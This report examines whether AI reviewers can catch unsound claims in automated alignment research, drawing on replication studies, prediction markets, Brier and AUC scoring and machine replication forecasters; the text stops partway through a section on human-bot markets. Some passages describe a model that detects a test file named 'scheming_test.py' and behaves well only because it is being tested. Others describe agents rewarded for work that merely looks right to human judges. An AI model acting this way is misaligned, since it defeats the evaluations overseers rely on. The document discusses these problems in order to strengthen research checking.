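# Can AI Reviewers Flag Unsound Research Well Enough to Check Automated Alignment Research?

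## What makes a claim unsound and a reviewer reliable

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Until recently, people did all the research on it. Now AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own, also propose methods, run experiments and write up results. This is called automated alignment research.

The agents are fast and cheap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents at the AI company Anthropic that worked for five days on one alignment problem, at about $22 per agent-hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. The agents' ideas can also be good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents' best methods beat one-shot ideas from 28 experienced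 human researchers.

Human checking has not sped up to match. OpenAI has what it calls an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, but people still evaluate the results, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. Ordinary peer review is already under strain. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* The conference also gave one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. That figure comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, whose own experiments put AI reviews ahead of reviews by well-paid human experts.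 And AI companies have more or less conceded that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI starts improving itself, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on several, that reads a paper and reports its faults. It may be used to check papers that an AI wrote. How useful that check is depends on how many real faults the reviewer finds, how many it invents, and whether it misses the same faults that the author missed.

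A weak check would do more damage in alignment than in most fields. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety conclusions even if no agent is attempting sabotage. In crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and experts may reasonably disagree about them. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers run substitute tests and judge what the results imply. Later experiments in physics tend to expose a bad judgement, but an AI developer might act on one and release the system before anyone finds the error.

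### Unsound, false, fraudulent and unimportant claims

A research claim is unsound if its stated evidence and methods do not support it, even if the claim is true. Consider an example adapted from Bowkis and colleagues. A research agent writes a test for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file scheming_test.py. The model being tested sees the file name and can tell that it is in a test. Suppose the model behaves well and the agent reports that the model does not scheme. The report may be correct, but a scheming model that had seen the file name would have behaved well too. The good behaviour is therefore no evidence either way, and the claim is unsound.

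A false claim does not match the world, but it can still rest on good evidence. Archaeologists dated a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago. In March 2026 an independent team dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, but the original team disputes the new dates, as The New York Times (2026) reported. If the new dates are right, the old claim was false, but it was unsound only if the first team's evidence did not support it. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that studies research quality, makes a similar distinction in its note *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). It says that "credible" does not mean "true" because most science contains uncertainty.

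Fraud depends on intent. A psychologist who invents the answers of 50 participants commits fraud, but the paper may still read as sound because the answers would support the conclusion if they were real. A reviewer who sees only the text is unlikely to detect careful fabrication. Many faults have more ordinary causes. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping, and note that many of these are unintentional.

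A claim's importance is also separate from its soundness. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated the work in an AI paper and failed to match its results. According to The New York Times, a journal rejected her report for lack of novelty, a reason unrelated to whether the report was sound. Journals and conferences weigh both importance and soundness when they decide what to publish, so their decisions are a poor standard for testing whether a reviewer can spot errors.

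### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Since researchers can't look up whether a claim is sound, they can repeat the work and see whether the result holds. There are three standard ways to do this. A claim is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. It is replicable if the same question, tested on new data, gets a similar answer. Older papers use these words loosely, and the Center for Open Science admits that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data and so tested replicability.

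The main measurements of all three come from one programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adam Russell, then a DARPA manager, wanted a kind of credit score for science that would show policymakers which findings to build on. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers worked on the programme, which took claims from 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Some teams repeated studies, while others had people or algorithms predict which claims would replicate and found that people predicted better.

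To measure reproducibility, Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers and looked for their data. They found shared data for only 144, and could rebuild the dataset for another 38 from original sources such as census records. They then assessed 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the reported figures (or within 0.05 for a p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance alone could produce a result). According to the Center for Open Science, the approximate rate was 91% for papers that shared both data and code, and 38% for papers whose dataset the team had to rebuild. The 74% covers only papers whose data were shared or could be rebuilt, which were a minority of the sample, and the rate for the rest may well be lower.

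Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each study's data to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Of these reanalyses, 34% came within a strict margin of 0.05 of the original result in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20. The analysts' conclusions varied less than their effect sizes, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

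Replication had the lowest success rate of the three when judged by the overall finding. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. Under the usual criterion, which requires a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples do not explain the failures to replicate, since the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

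The other 51% are not necessarily unsound. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can miss a real effect, or differ from the original in a way that matters more than anyone expected. They give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Whether a replication today should use Obama or the current president depends on what the original claim was about. They also chose only positive results to replicate, some of which will have been chance overestimates that were bound to shrink. The replication rate also depends on the criterion for success. Across 13 published criteria, it ranged from 29% (the original effect lies inside the replication's margin of error) to 75% (the old and new data, pooled, still show an effect). There is also no agreed rate to aim for. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues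 that exploratory research should replicate less often than applied research.

SCORE found little sign that a claim that passes one of these tests will usually pass the others, as it would if they all tracked one underlying quality. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations between pairs of the three measures of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably distorted, because a claim's success in reproduction partly decided whether it was tested for robustness. Fields also ranked differently on different measures. Education had the highest estimated replicability (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability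 (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%), though the margins of error are wide.

Each test of a claim holds something fixed and will miss faults in whatever it holds fixed. Reproduction keeps the original code, so a coding error gives the same wrong number again. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 034* of a newsletter on AI in science that, in one audit of 110 published economics and political science articles, 26 contained substantive coding errors, although 85% of the articles were reproducible. At least nine of the 26 must therefore have reproduced despite their errors. Robustness checks keep the data, so a biased sample stays biased. Replication usually keeps the design. If models behave well in an evaluation because they see a file named scheming_test.py, rerunning it on new models with the same file name will give the same misleading result.

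A claim can therefore pass all three tests and still be unsound. A study that grades AI reviewers against replication outcomes measures how well they predict replication, but it may provide very little evidence about whether they can find a coding error or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

### How to score a reviewer

Take a reviewer that sorts claims into two piles, flagged and passed. Three ratios describe how well it does:

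- recall = unsound claims flagged ÷ all unsound claims
- precision = unsound claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged
- false-positive rate = sound claims flagged ÷ all sound claims

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer that flags everything has 100% recall, but it also has a 100% false-positive rate and is useless. False-positive rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because they are counted over different units, such as claims or whole papers. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and a sound paper contains ten claims. If the errors are independent, the paper has a 65% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the reviewer's false-positive rate is 10% per claim but 65% per paper.

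Some reviewers give a probability instead of a verdict, for example a 70% chance that a claim will replicate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often claims succeed. If 90% of them do, a forecaster who says 90% every time scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish claims that succeed from those that fail.

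The AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures just that ability to tell claims apart:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs, and a forecaster who ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so someone who gives 51% to every success and 49% to every failure has a perfect AUC. Their Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

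### A hypothetical reviewer and 1,000 claims

In an invented example that shows how the ratios fit together, 200 of 1,000 research claims are unsound. A reviewer flags 71% of the unsound claims and 10% of the sound ones.

The reviewer flags 142 of the 200 unsound claims and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so 142 of its 222 flags are correct, a precision of 64%. It passes the other 778 claims, of which 58, or 7.5%, are unsound.

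Without review, 20% of the claims would be unsound, compared with 7.5% of those the reviewer passes, and people need to look at only 222 claims instead of 1,000. But alignment researchers want to combine many findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be dangerous. If an assessment rested on 20 claims drawn at random from those that passed, the chance that all 20 were sound would be only about one in five.

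The result also depends heavily on how many claims were unsound to begin with. If s is that share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

unsound share of passed claims = s(1 − r) ÷ [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

Mathematics gives some real values for s. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, charts how often counterexamples were found to papers on the preprint server arXiv. Major errors, which force the authors to rework a central claim, turned up in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure represents two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Both figures are minimums because they count only the errors that were found. The table applies the same hypothetical reviewer to each share.

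| Share of claims that are unsound | Precision of the flags | Unsound share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 5.95% | 31% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 64% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 24% |

In the top row, very few of the papers that pass are unsound, but nine flags in ten are wrong, and people who check them may soon stop. In the bottom row, nearly every flag is right, but a quarter of the papers that pass are unsound. The reviewer is the same in both rows, so a precision figure from one collection of papers does not carry over to another with a different share of errors.

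No one knows which row applies to automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment research at a given moment could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that people might be unable to tell which. They also argue that training on human approval rewards agents for work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. If AI reviewers also tended to miss these errors and their recall fell from 71% to 40%, the unsound share of passed claims in the 1,000-claim example would nearly double, from 7.5% to 14%.

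## How well crowds predict replication

Replications are slow and expensive, so researchers have asked groups of people to read a study and forecast whether it would replicate. The forecasters usually work from the paper without new data, which makes their record a useful human benchmark for AI reviewers.

### How a replication market works

The economist Robin Hanson first suggested betting on scientific results, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. In a replication market, people bet on studies that a separate team plans to repeat. Each study has a contract that pays one token if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. The organisers define "replicates" in advance, usually by statistical significance. They give traders their starting tokens and later exchange winnings for money.

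Suppose a contract pays 1 token if a study replicates and costs 0.50 tokens. A trader who thinks the study has a 70% chance of replicating expects the contract to pay 0.70 on average, for a gain of 0.20. Buying pushes the price up, while someone who has noticed a weakness in the study can profit by selling, which pushes it down. Once nobody expects to profit from further trading, the price is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability of replication. It is only a rough estimate because prices also depend on how many tokens traders have and how much risk they will take.

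A small market may have nobody on the other side of a trade. The markets analysed by Gordon (2021), in *Estimating credibility of science claims*, a doctoral thesis, solved this with an automated market maker, a program that always trades at a price set by a formula. The formula is called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with:

- b × ln(q ÷ p) tokens if the study replicates
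- b × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) tokens if it fails

The constant b sets how many tokens it takes to move the price. If b is 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 earns 34 tokens if the study replicates and loses 51 if it fails. A trader who believes the study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain about 8 tokens from this move, and would expect to gain less by stopping at any other price. The rule therefore rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe is right.

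A prediction market can settle a bet only if someone runs the replication. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a plan to forecast 3,000 claims, of which other teams would test only about 250. Most bets would never pay out, so traders might study only the claims they expected to be tested. One remedy is a decision market, in which prices help determine which studies are replicated and every study has some chance of selection. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 experiments. The team then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Studies with middling prices are presumably harder to predict,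 and this design tested only two of them.

### Surveys and structured groups

A survey is simpler than a prediction market. Each person privately estimates the probability that each study will replicate, and the organisers average the answers. These averages tend to be closer to 50% than market prices are.

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne has people discuss claims in small groups, using a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each member first reads the claim alone and gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of its chance of replicating, with reasons. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them. Members privately revise their estimates, and a formula combines the results. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that members don't have to agree on a verdict because this helps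 guard against groupthink.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial in which five groups of five people assessed 25 claims. Each claim took a group about half an hour, or two and a half person-hours. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. Discussion improved 254 of the 625 individual forecasts and worsened 121. The 84% may overstate the participants' accuracy, because other teams had already tried to replicate these claims and some participants may have known the results. Eighteen of the 25 had experience with replication studies. The organisers removed ten claims that had been in the news and asked anyone who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but such a person could still have used that knowledge in their own estimate.

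### The record so far

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first replication markets in 2012 and 2014, on 44 findings from three psychology journals, and published the results in 2015. Gordon's thesis includes 40 of these findings. If a price or survey average above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the market was right about 28 of them and the survey about 23. Only 15 of the 40 replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 25, two more than the survey and three fewer than the market.

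Gordon pooled these data with data from three later projects, for a total of 103 findings. The markets correctly predicted 75 outcomes (73%) and the surveys 68 (66%). This difference could be due to chance, but market prices had clearly smaller errors on average. The correlation with replication outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for surveys. Both crowds were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did.

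This optimism matters if the market is to work as a reviewer. If a price below 0.50 counts as a flag, the markets flagged 31 findings, of which 28 failed to replicate, a precision of 90%. But 53 findings failed in total, so recall was only 53%. Of the 72 findings that the markets passed, 25 (35%) failed, so a high price gave little assurance that a finding would replicate. Gordon adds that some of the failures may have been real effects that the lower-powered replications missed.

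Later results have mostly been weaker. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey averages. Traders expected 70% of the findings to replicate, and 57% did. The market's Brier score was 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. These estimates are rough because there were only 28 findings. The market correlation was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16.

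The hardest test used "fast science", research done in a hurry to guide policy in an emergency. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, and 88 undergraduates used the repliCATS procedure to assess claims from the first months of the pandemic. On the 29 claims with adequate replications, the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 69% before discussion to 64% after it, while the undergraduate groups' accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would also have been right 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 did.

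Experience may matter more when the task is closer to what people know. Nobody is an expert on all the topics in that study, which included COVID-19 humour in Italy. Also, 13 of the 29 replications used existing datasets, and the experienced groups predicted these less accurately (54% right, compared with 72% for replications that collected new data).

The table compares the accuracy figures from Gordon, Chandrashekar and colleagues, and the COVID-19 study with the score from always predicting the more common outcome. A real forecaster would not know in advance which outcome would be more common, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the crowds.

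| Findings | Number | Replicated | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber's markets) | 40 | 38% | 63% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Experiments in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| The four projects above, pooled | 103 | 49% | 51% | 73% | 66% |
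| Classic findings | 28 | 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 66% | 69% | 72% |

Crowds have also done worse. The COVID-19 study recounts that markets and surveys got only 50% right on 22 tests of whether established theories held in new settings, and that experts got 30% right on five cancer experiments in mice, none of which replicated.

### Does the "best measure" flatter the crowd?

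The SCORE programme collected by far the largest set of forecasts. One team, Replication Markets, used markets and paid surveys, while repliCATS used its discussion groups. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS "by best performing metric". The underlying paper, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), reports those two figures the other way round. It gives a range of 68% to 76% for Replication Markets, with a median of 73%, and 59% to 78% for repliCATS, with a median of 68%. The teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check them against only 37 replications.

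Picking the best of many measures after seeing the results inflates the score. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, the project combined its participants' judgements in 38 ways. If 38 independent methods each had a true accuracy of 68%, the luckiest would be expected to score about 84% on 37 claims. The real methods all use the same judgements, so their scores rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. The medians are still the safer figures, though an accuracy of 73% on 37 claims has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

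The objection lowers the estimate, but not to chance. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, and the lowest AUC from any measure was 0.68, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What the crowd responds to

Much of the crowd's success may come from the original p-value. In Gordon's data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. These rates imply that predicting replication from this cutoff alone would have been right on 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets. Market prices did carry some extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule. In the COVID-19 markets, the organisers set each opening price from the original p-value alone. These opening prices were right 76% of the time, while the final prices after trading were right 69% of the time.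 The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have made the predictions worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

The plausibility of a finding also helps people predict whether it will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate judged 27 findings and were right 59% of the time. Telling participants how strong the original evidence was raised this to 67%. Wintle and colleagues found that their more accurate participants gave a wider range of reasons and more often mentioned the size of the effect and reputation, such as that of the research field.

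A forecaster can use a study's p-values and effect sizes without understanding its subject, because it is enough to know that weak evidence and small effects often fail to replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues found no significant link between forecasters' self-rated knowledge of a study's topic and their accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, the experienced participants' forecasts tracked market prices much more closely than the undergraduates' did (a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.35), but they were no more accurate. Training seems to have taught the experienced participants to judge claims in similar ways without improving their accuracy. Loyalty may also influence forecasts, since Gordon reports that forecasters expected higher replication rates in their own fields than in others.

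Crowds, then, seem to know mostly which kinds of claim tend to replicate. That helps in deciding which of 3,000 papers to test first, but is less useful in a new field such as automated alignment research, where forecasters have few past replications to learn from.

### A surprising truth and a familiar falsehood

Suppose two claims go against the usual pattern. One is surprising but true, and its small first study gave a p-value of 0.03. The other is false but sounds familiar, and its study gave a p-value of 0.001 by chance. Traders who went only by the success rates in Gordon's data would price the true claim at 0.28 and the false one at 0.74.

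A trader with better information could make a large profit by correcting these prices. Someone who had privately tested the surprising claim and gave it a 90% chance of replicating would expect to gain 0.62 tokens on each contract. Someone who knew that the familiar effect did not exist would expect to gain about 0.71 by selling, since only about 2.5% of replications would find it by chance. But traders can only profit from knowledge they already have, so if nobody has run a test or found a flaw in the study, both prices stay wrong.

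Results from the pooled markets suggest that crowds accept plausible but false findings more often than they reject true ones. Of the 103 findings, 25 failed to replicate after the market had priced them above 0.50, while only three replicated after it had priced them below 0.50. Some of the 25 may still be true, but anyone who relied on the market's approval would have accepted all of them.

Markets have even more trouble exposing a fault in a study's design. In the scheming test with the revealing file name, for example, a replication that kept the file name would probably succeed, so a trader who spotted the flaw would make money by betting that the claim will replicate. The more traders noticed the flaw, the higher the price of the unsound claim would go.

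## How well algorithms predict replication

Discussion groups need hours of people's time for each claim, and markets take months to organise, but a program can score a claim in minutes. Even a program that was only as accurate as the groups and markets would let journals and funders sort far more papers than people have time to read.

The programs in this section use a paper's text, or facts about the paper such as its p-values and authors, to estimate the probability that a replication would succeed. They do not reanalyse the paper's data, as some other programs do.

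### Early models of numbers and wording

The early results were good. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* describes statistical models that predicted whether a study would replicate from basic facts such as its sample size and effect size. In a preregistered test, where researchers fix their method before seeing the outcomes, the models were right 71% of the time and had an AUC of 0.73.

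In a 2020 *PNAS* paper, Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi tried to predict whether a study would replicate from the paper's prose, without its numbers. Uzzi suspected that researchers who doubt an experiment unknowingly reveal it in their wording. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), from the authors' own university, explains the method. The team first counted how often each word appeared next to every other word in two million scientific abstracts, which gave a numerical map of how scientists use words. They then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. On hundreds of papers it had not seen, the model predicted the outcome correctly 65% to 78% of the time.

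Uzzi called the research very preliminary, and nobody could tell which patterns the model was using. The same three authors later trained a similar model on 388 papers and used it to estimate replication rates for more than 14,000 others. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, obtained the data and found 37 duplicate entries and three papers with conflicting labels. Duplicates are a problem because one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test data, so the model is tested on a paper it was trained on. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model, its AUC was 0.68, below the published 0.74. After they cleaned the data and tuned the model, it rose to 0.76, so the duplicates probably don't explain the original score.

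A bigger worry is that the model seems to have been partly scoring style. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found that its predictions were significantly correlated with 75 of 220 measures of language, such as the number of nouns. Only five of these correlations remained significant after a strict correction for running so many tests, but 75 is far more than the 11 or so that chance alone would produce. Style and replication rates both vary between journals and subfields, so a model can do well on old papers by inferring roughly where each one came from. That would be little help with papers written by AI, because an agent can rewrite a weak study in confident prose without changing anything about the study.

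### SCORE's three systems

The SCORE programme funded three teams to build automated forecasters. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which bots trade with one another. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Besides bot markets, the teams used models based on features that people can interpret, networks of linked facts, and programs that break a paper's argument into its parts.

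Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The spread of the systems' scores did modestly match that of human judgements, which is closer to what the teams had designed them to do. SCORE had far more human forecasts than replication outcomes, so the systems learned to predict what experts would say about a claim.

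That design allows only low accuracy, because the experts are often wrong and the system imitates them imperfectly. Suppose the experts' forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes, and a system's scores correlate at 0.5 with those forecasts. If the system has no other information about the outcomes, its scores will correlate with them at only 0.25.

The Center for Open Science concluded that SCORE gave weaker evidence for machine forecasting than earlier studies had. The Center's director, Brian Nosek, told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own.

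### Calibration and resolution

The Center launched a public competition in 2025, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, to see whether newer methods could do better. It ranked teams by Brier score, which measures together two abilities that matter for different uses.

Calibration measures how closely a program's forecasts match the rates at which claims replicate. If a program is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance of replicating will replicate. Resolution measures how much the replication rate differs between claims with high forecasts and claims with low ones. A program that forecasts the average replication rate for every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

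To calculate both, sort the claims into groups that received the same forecast. Group k has nₖ claims, a forecast of pₖ, and a share ōₖ that replicated. The share of all N claims that replicated is ō. Then:

- Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²
- calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)²

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. It is highest, at 0.25, when exactly half of them replicate.

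Suppose 50 of 100 claims replicate. A careful forecaster gives 50 claims a 70% chance, and 35 of them replicate. The forecaster gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 replicate. The calibration error is zero, the resolution is 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.21. An overconfident forecaster sorts the claims into the same two groups but gives them 95% and 5%. The resolution is still 0.04, but the calibration error is now 0.0625, so the Brier score rises to 0.27. That is worse than always saying 50%, even though both forecasters rank the claims equally well, with an AUC of 0.70.

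An editor deciding which papers to check first needs resolution, while someone deciding how far to rely on one paper also needs calibration.

### Three rounds of the Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. Teams could use any automated method, including language models and agents. They trained their methods on hundreds of past replication outcomes, then scored 132 claims from SCORE. For each claim, they received the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value.

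All ten teams did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. They did better than random numbers, but this is weak evidence of skill because random numbers have an expected Brier score of 0.33. The claims the teams rated highest were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than those they rated lowest.

The organisers then released the outcomes from the first round for training and gave teams 130 new SCORE claims to forecast. This time all 15 teams beat 0.25. The third round used claims from a different programme, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The table gives the Center for Open Science's results, using each team's best set of forecasts. The "gap" is the difference in replication rate between the fifth of claims that teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

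| Round | Source of claims | Claims | Replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SCORE | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | SCORE | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | Health behaviour | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

A Brier score of 0.25 is an easy threshold to beat. A team that gave every second-round claim the same 52% chance of replicating, the replication rate from the first round, would have scored 0.248 and passed. Choosing each team's best set after seeing the outcomes also makes the teams look somewhat more accurate than they were.

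The other measures show that the improvement was real. A preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Always predicting success would have been right 55% of the time in the second round. The preprint also reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether these claims would replicate, depending on the comparison. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the newly released outcomes and how much from better methods, since seven of the 15 teams were also new.

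A typical second-round entry would still miss most failures if used as a reviewer. If the fifth of claims it rated lowest counts as flagged, about 17 of the 26 flagged claims failed to replicate, a precision of 67%. But about 58 claims failed in total, so recall was about 30%. Of the claims it rated highest, 22% also failed.

A much simpler method, sorting findings by p-value alone, may do about as well. In Gordon's pooled data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated 46 percentage points more often than the rest. That gap covers every finding, while the Challenge's 45-point gap is only between the two extremes. Gordon's findings came from different projects, so the p-value may be less informative for SCORE claims. But the teams had the p-values for many of their claims, and any program that needs a language model should at least beat a rule based on them.

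The Center for Open Science will not call automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research until models consistently score below 0.20. If half of all claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated program could reach 0.20 by sorting them into two equal groups, one that replicates 72% of the time and another that replicates 28%.

### What happened when the field changed

The third round is the closest the Challenge comes to a test on a new field, but the change of field is fairly small. SCORE already included some health research, and both sets of claims came from studies of people.

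The teams mostly kept their ability to rank claims after the move. Claims they rated highly were still about twice as likely to replicate as claims they rated poorly. The gap between the two groups fell from 45 points to 32, but this may be noise, since each group is a fifth of the 41 claims, or only about eight.

Calibration worsened more. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the replication rates from the earlier rounds, which were up to nine percentage points higher than in the third. A team that ignored the claims' content and forecast the average of the first two rounds, about 53.5%, for every claim would have scored 0.254 and failed, though the same approach would have passed a round earlier.

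The changed replication rate can't be the whole explanation. Forecasts that are all ten percentage points too high add only 0.01 to the Brier score of an otherwise well-calibrated program, but several teams had relatively high scores (higher is worse). The forecasts were furthest off for the claims that teams were most confident would replicate, which replicated much less often than predicted. An AI reviewer with the same fault would be least reliable on the claims that people were least likely to recheck.

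Recalibrating the forecasts for a new field requires replication outcomes from that field. Forty replications would be enough to estimate the overall success rate to within about 15 percentage points, but correcting the high and low forecasts separately would take many more. Until automated alignment research has enough replications, a program trained on social science might help decide which alignment claims to test first, but its forecast of 80% shouldn't be used in an overall safety assessment as an 80% chance that the claim is right.

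### Markets with people and bots

Algorithms and people might predict replication better together if they make different mistakes. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, put algorithms and people in the same markets.

Each bot represented one past replication study. The team described every paper by 41 features, such as its statistics, authors, journal and funding, and gave each bot the features of its own study. A bot could buy only contracts that matched its study's outcome, either "will replicate" or "will not replicate", and it traded when a new paper's features were close enough to its own. During training on 402 outcomes, profitable bots survived and produced slightly altered copies.

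In April 2023, 97 researchers joined the bots to trade on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Each person had $25 per market and each bot had $500. For 15 of the claims, the team also ran human-only markets.

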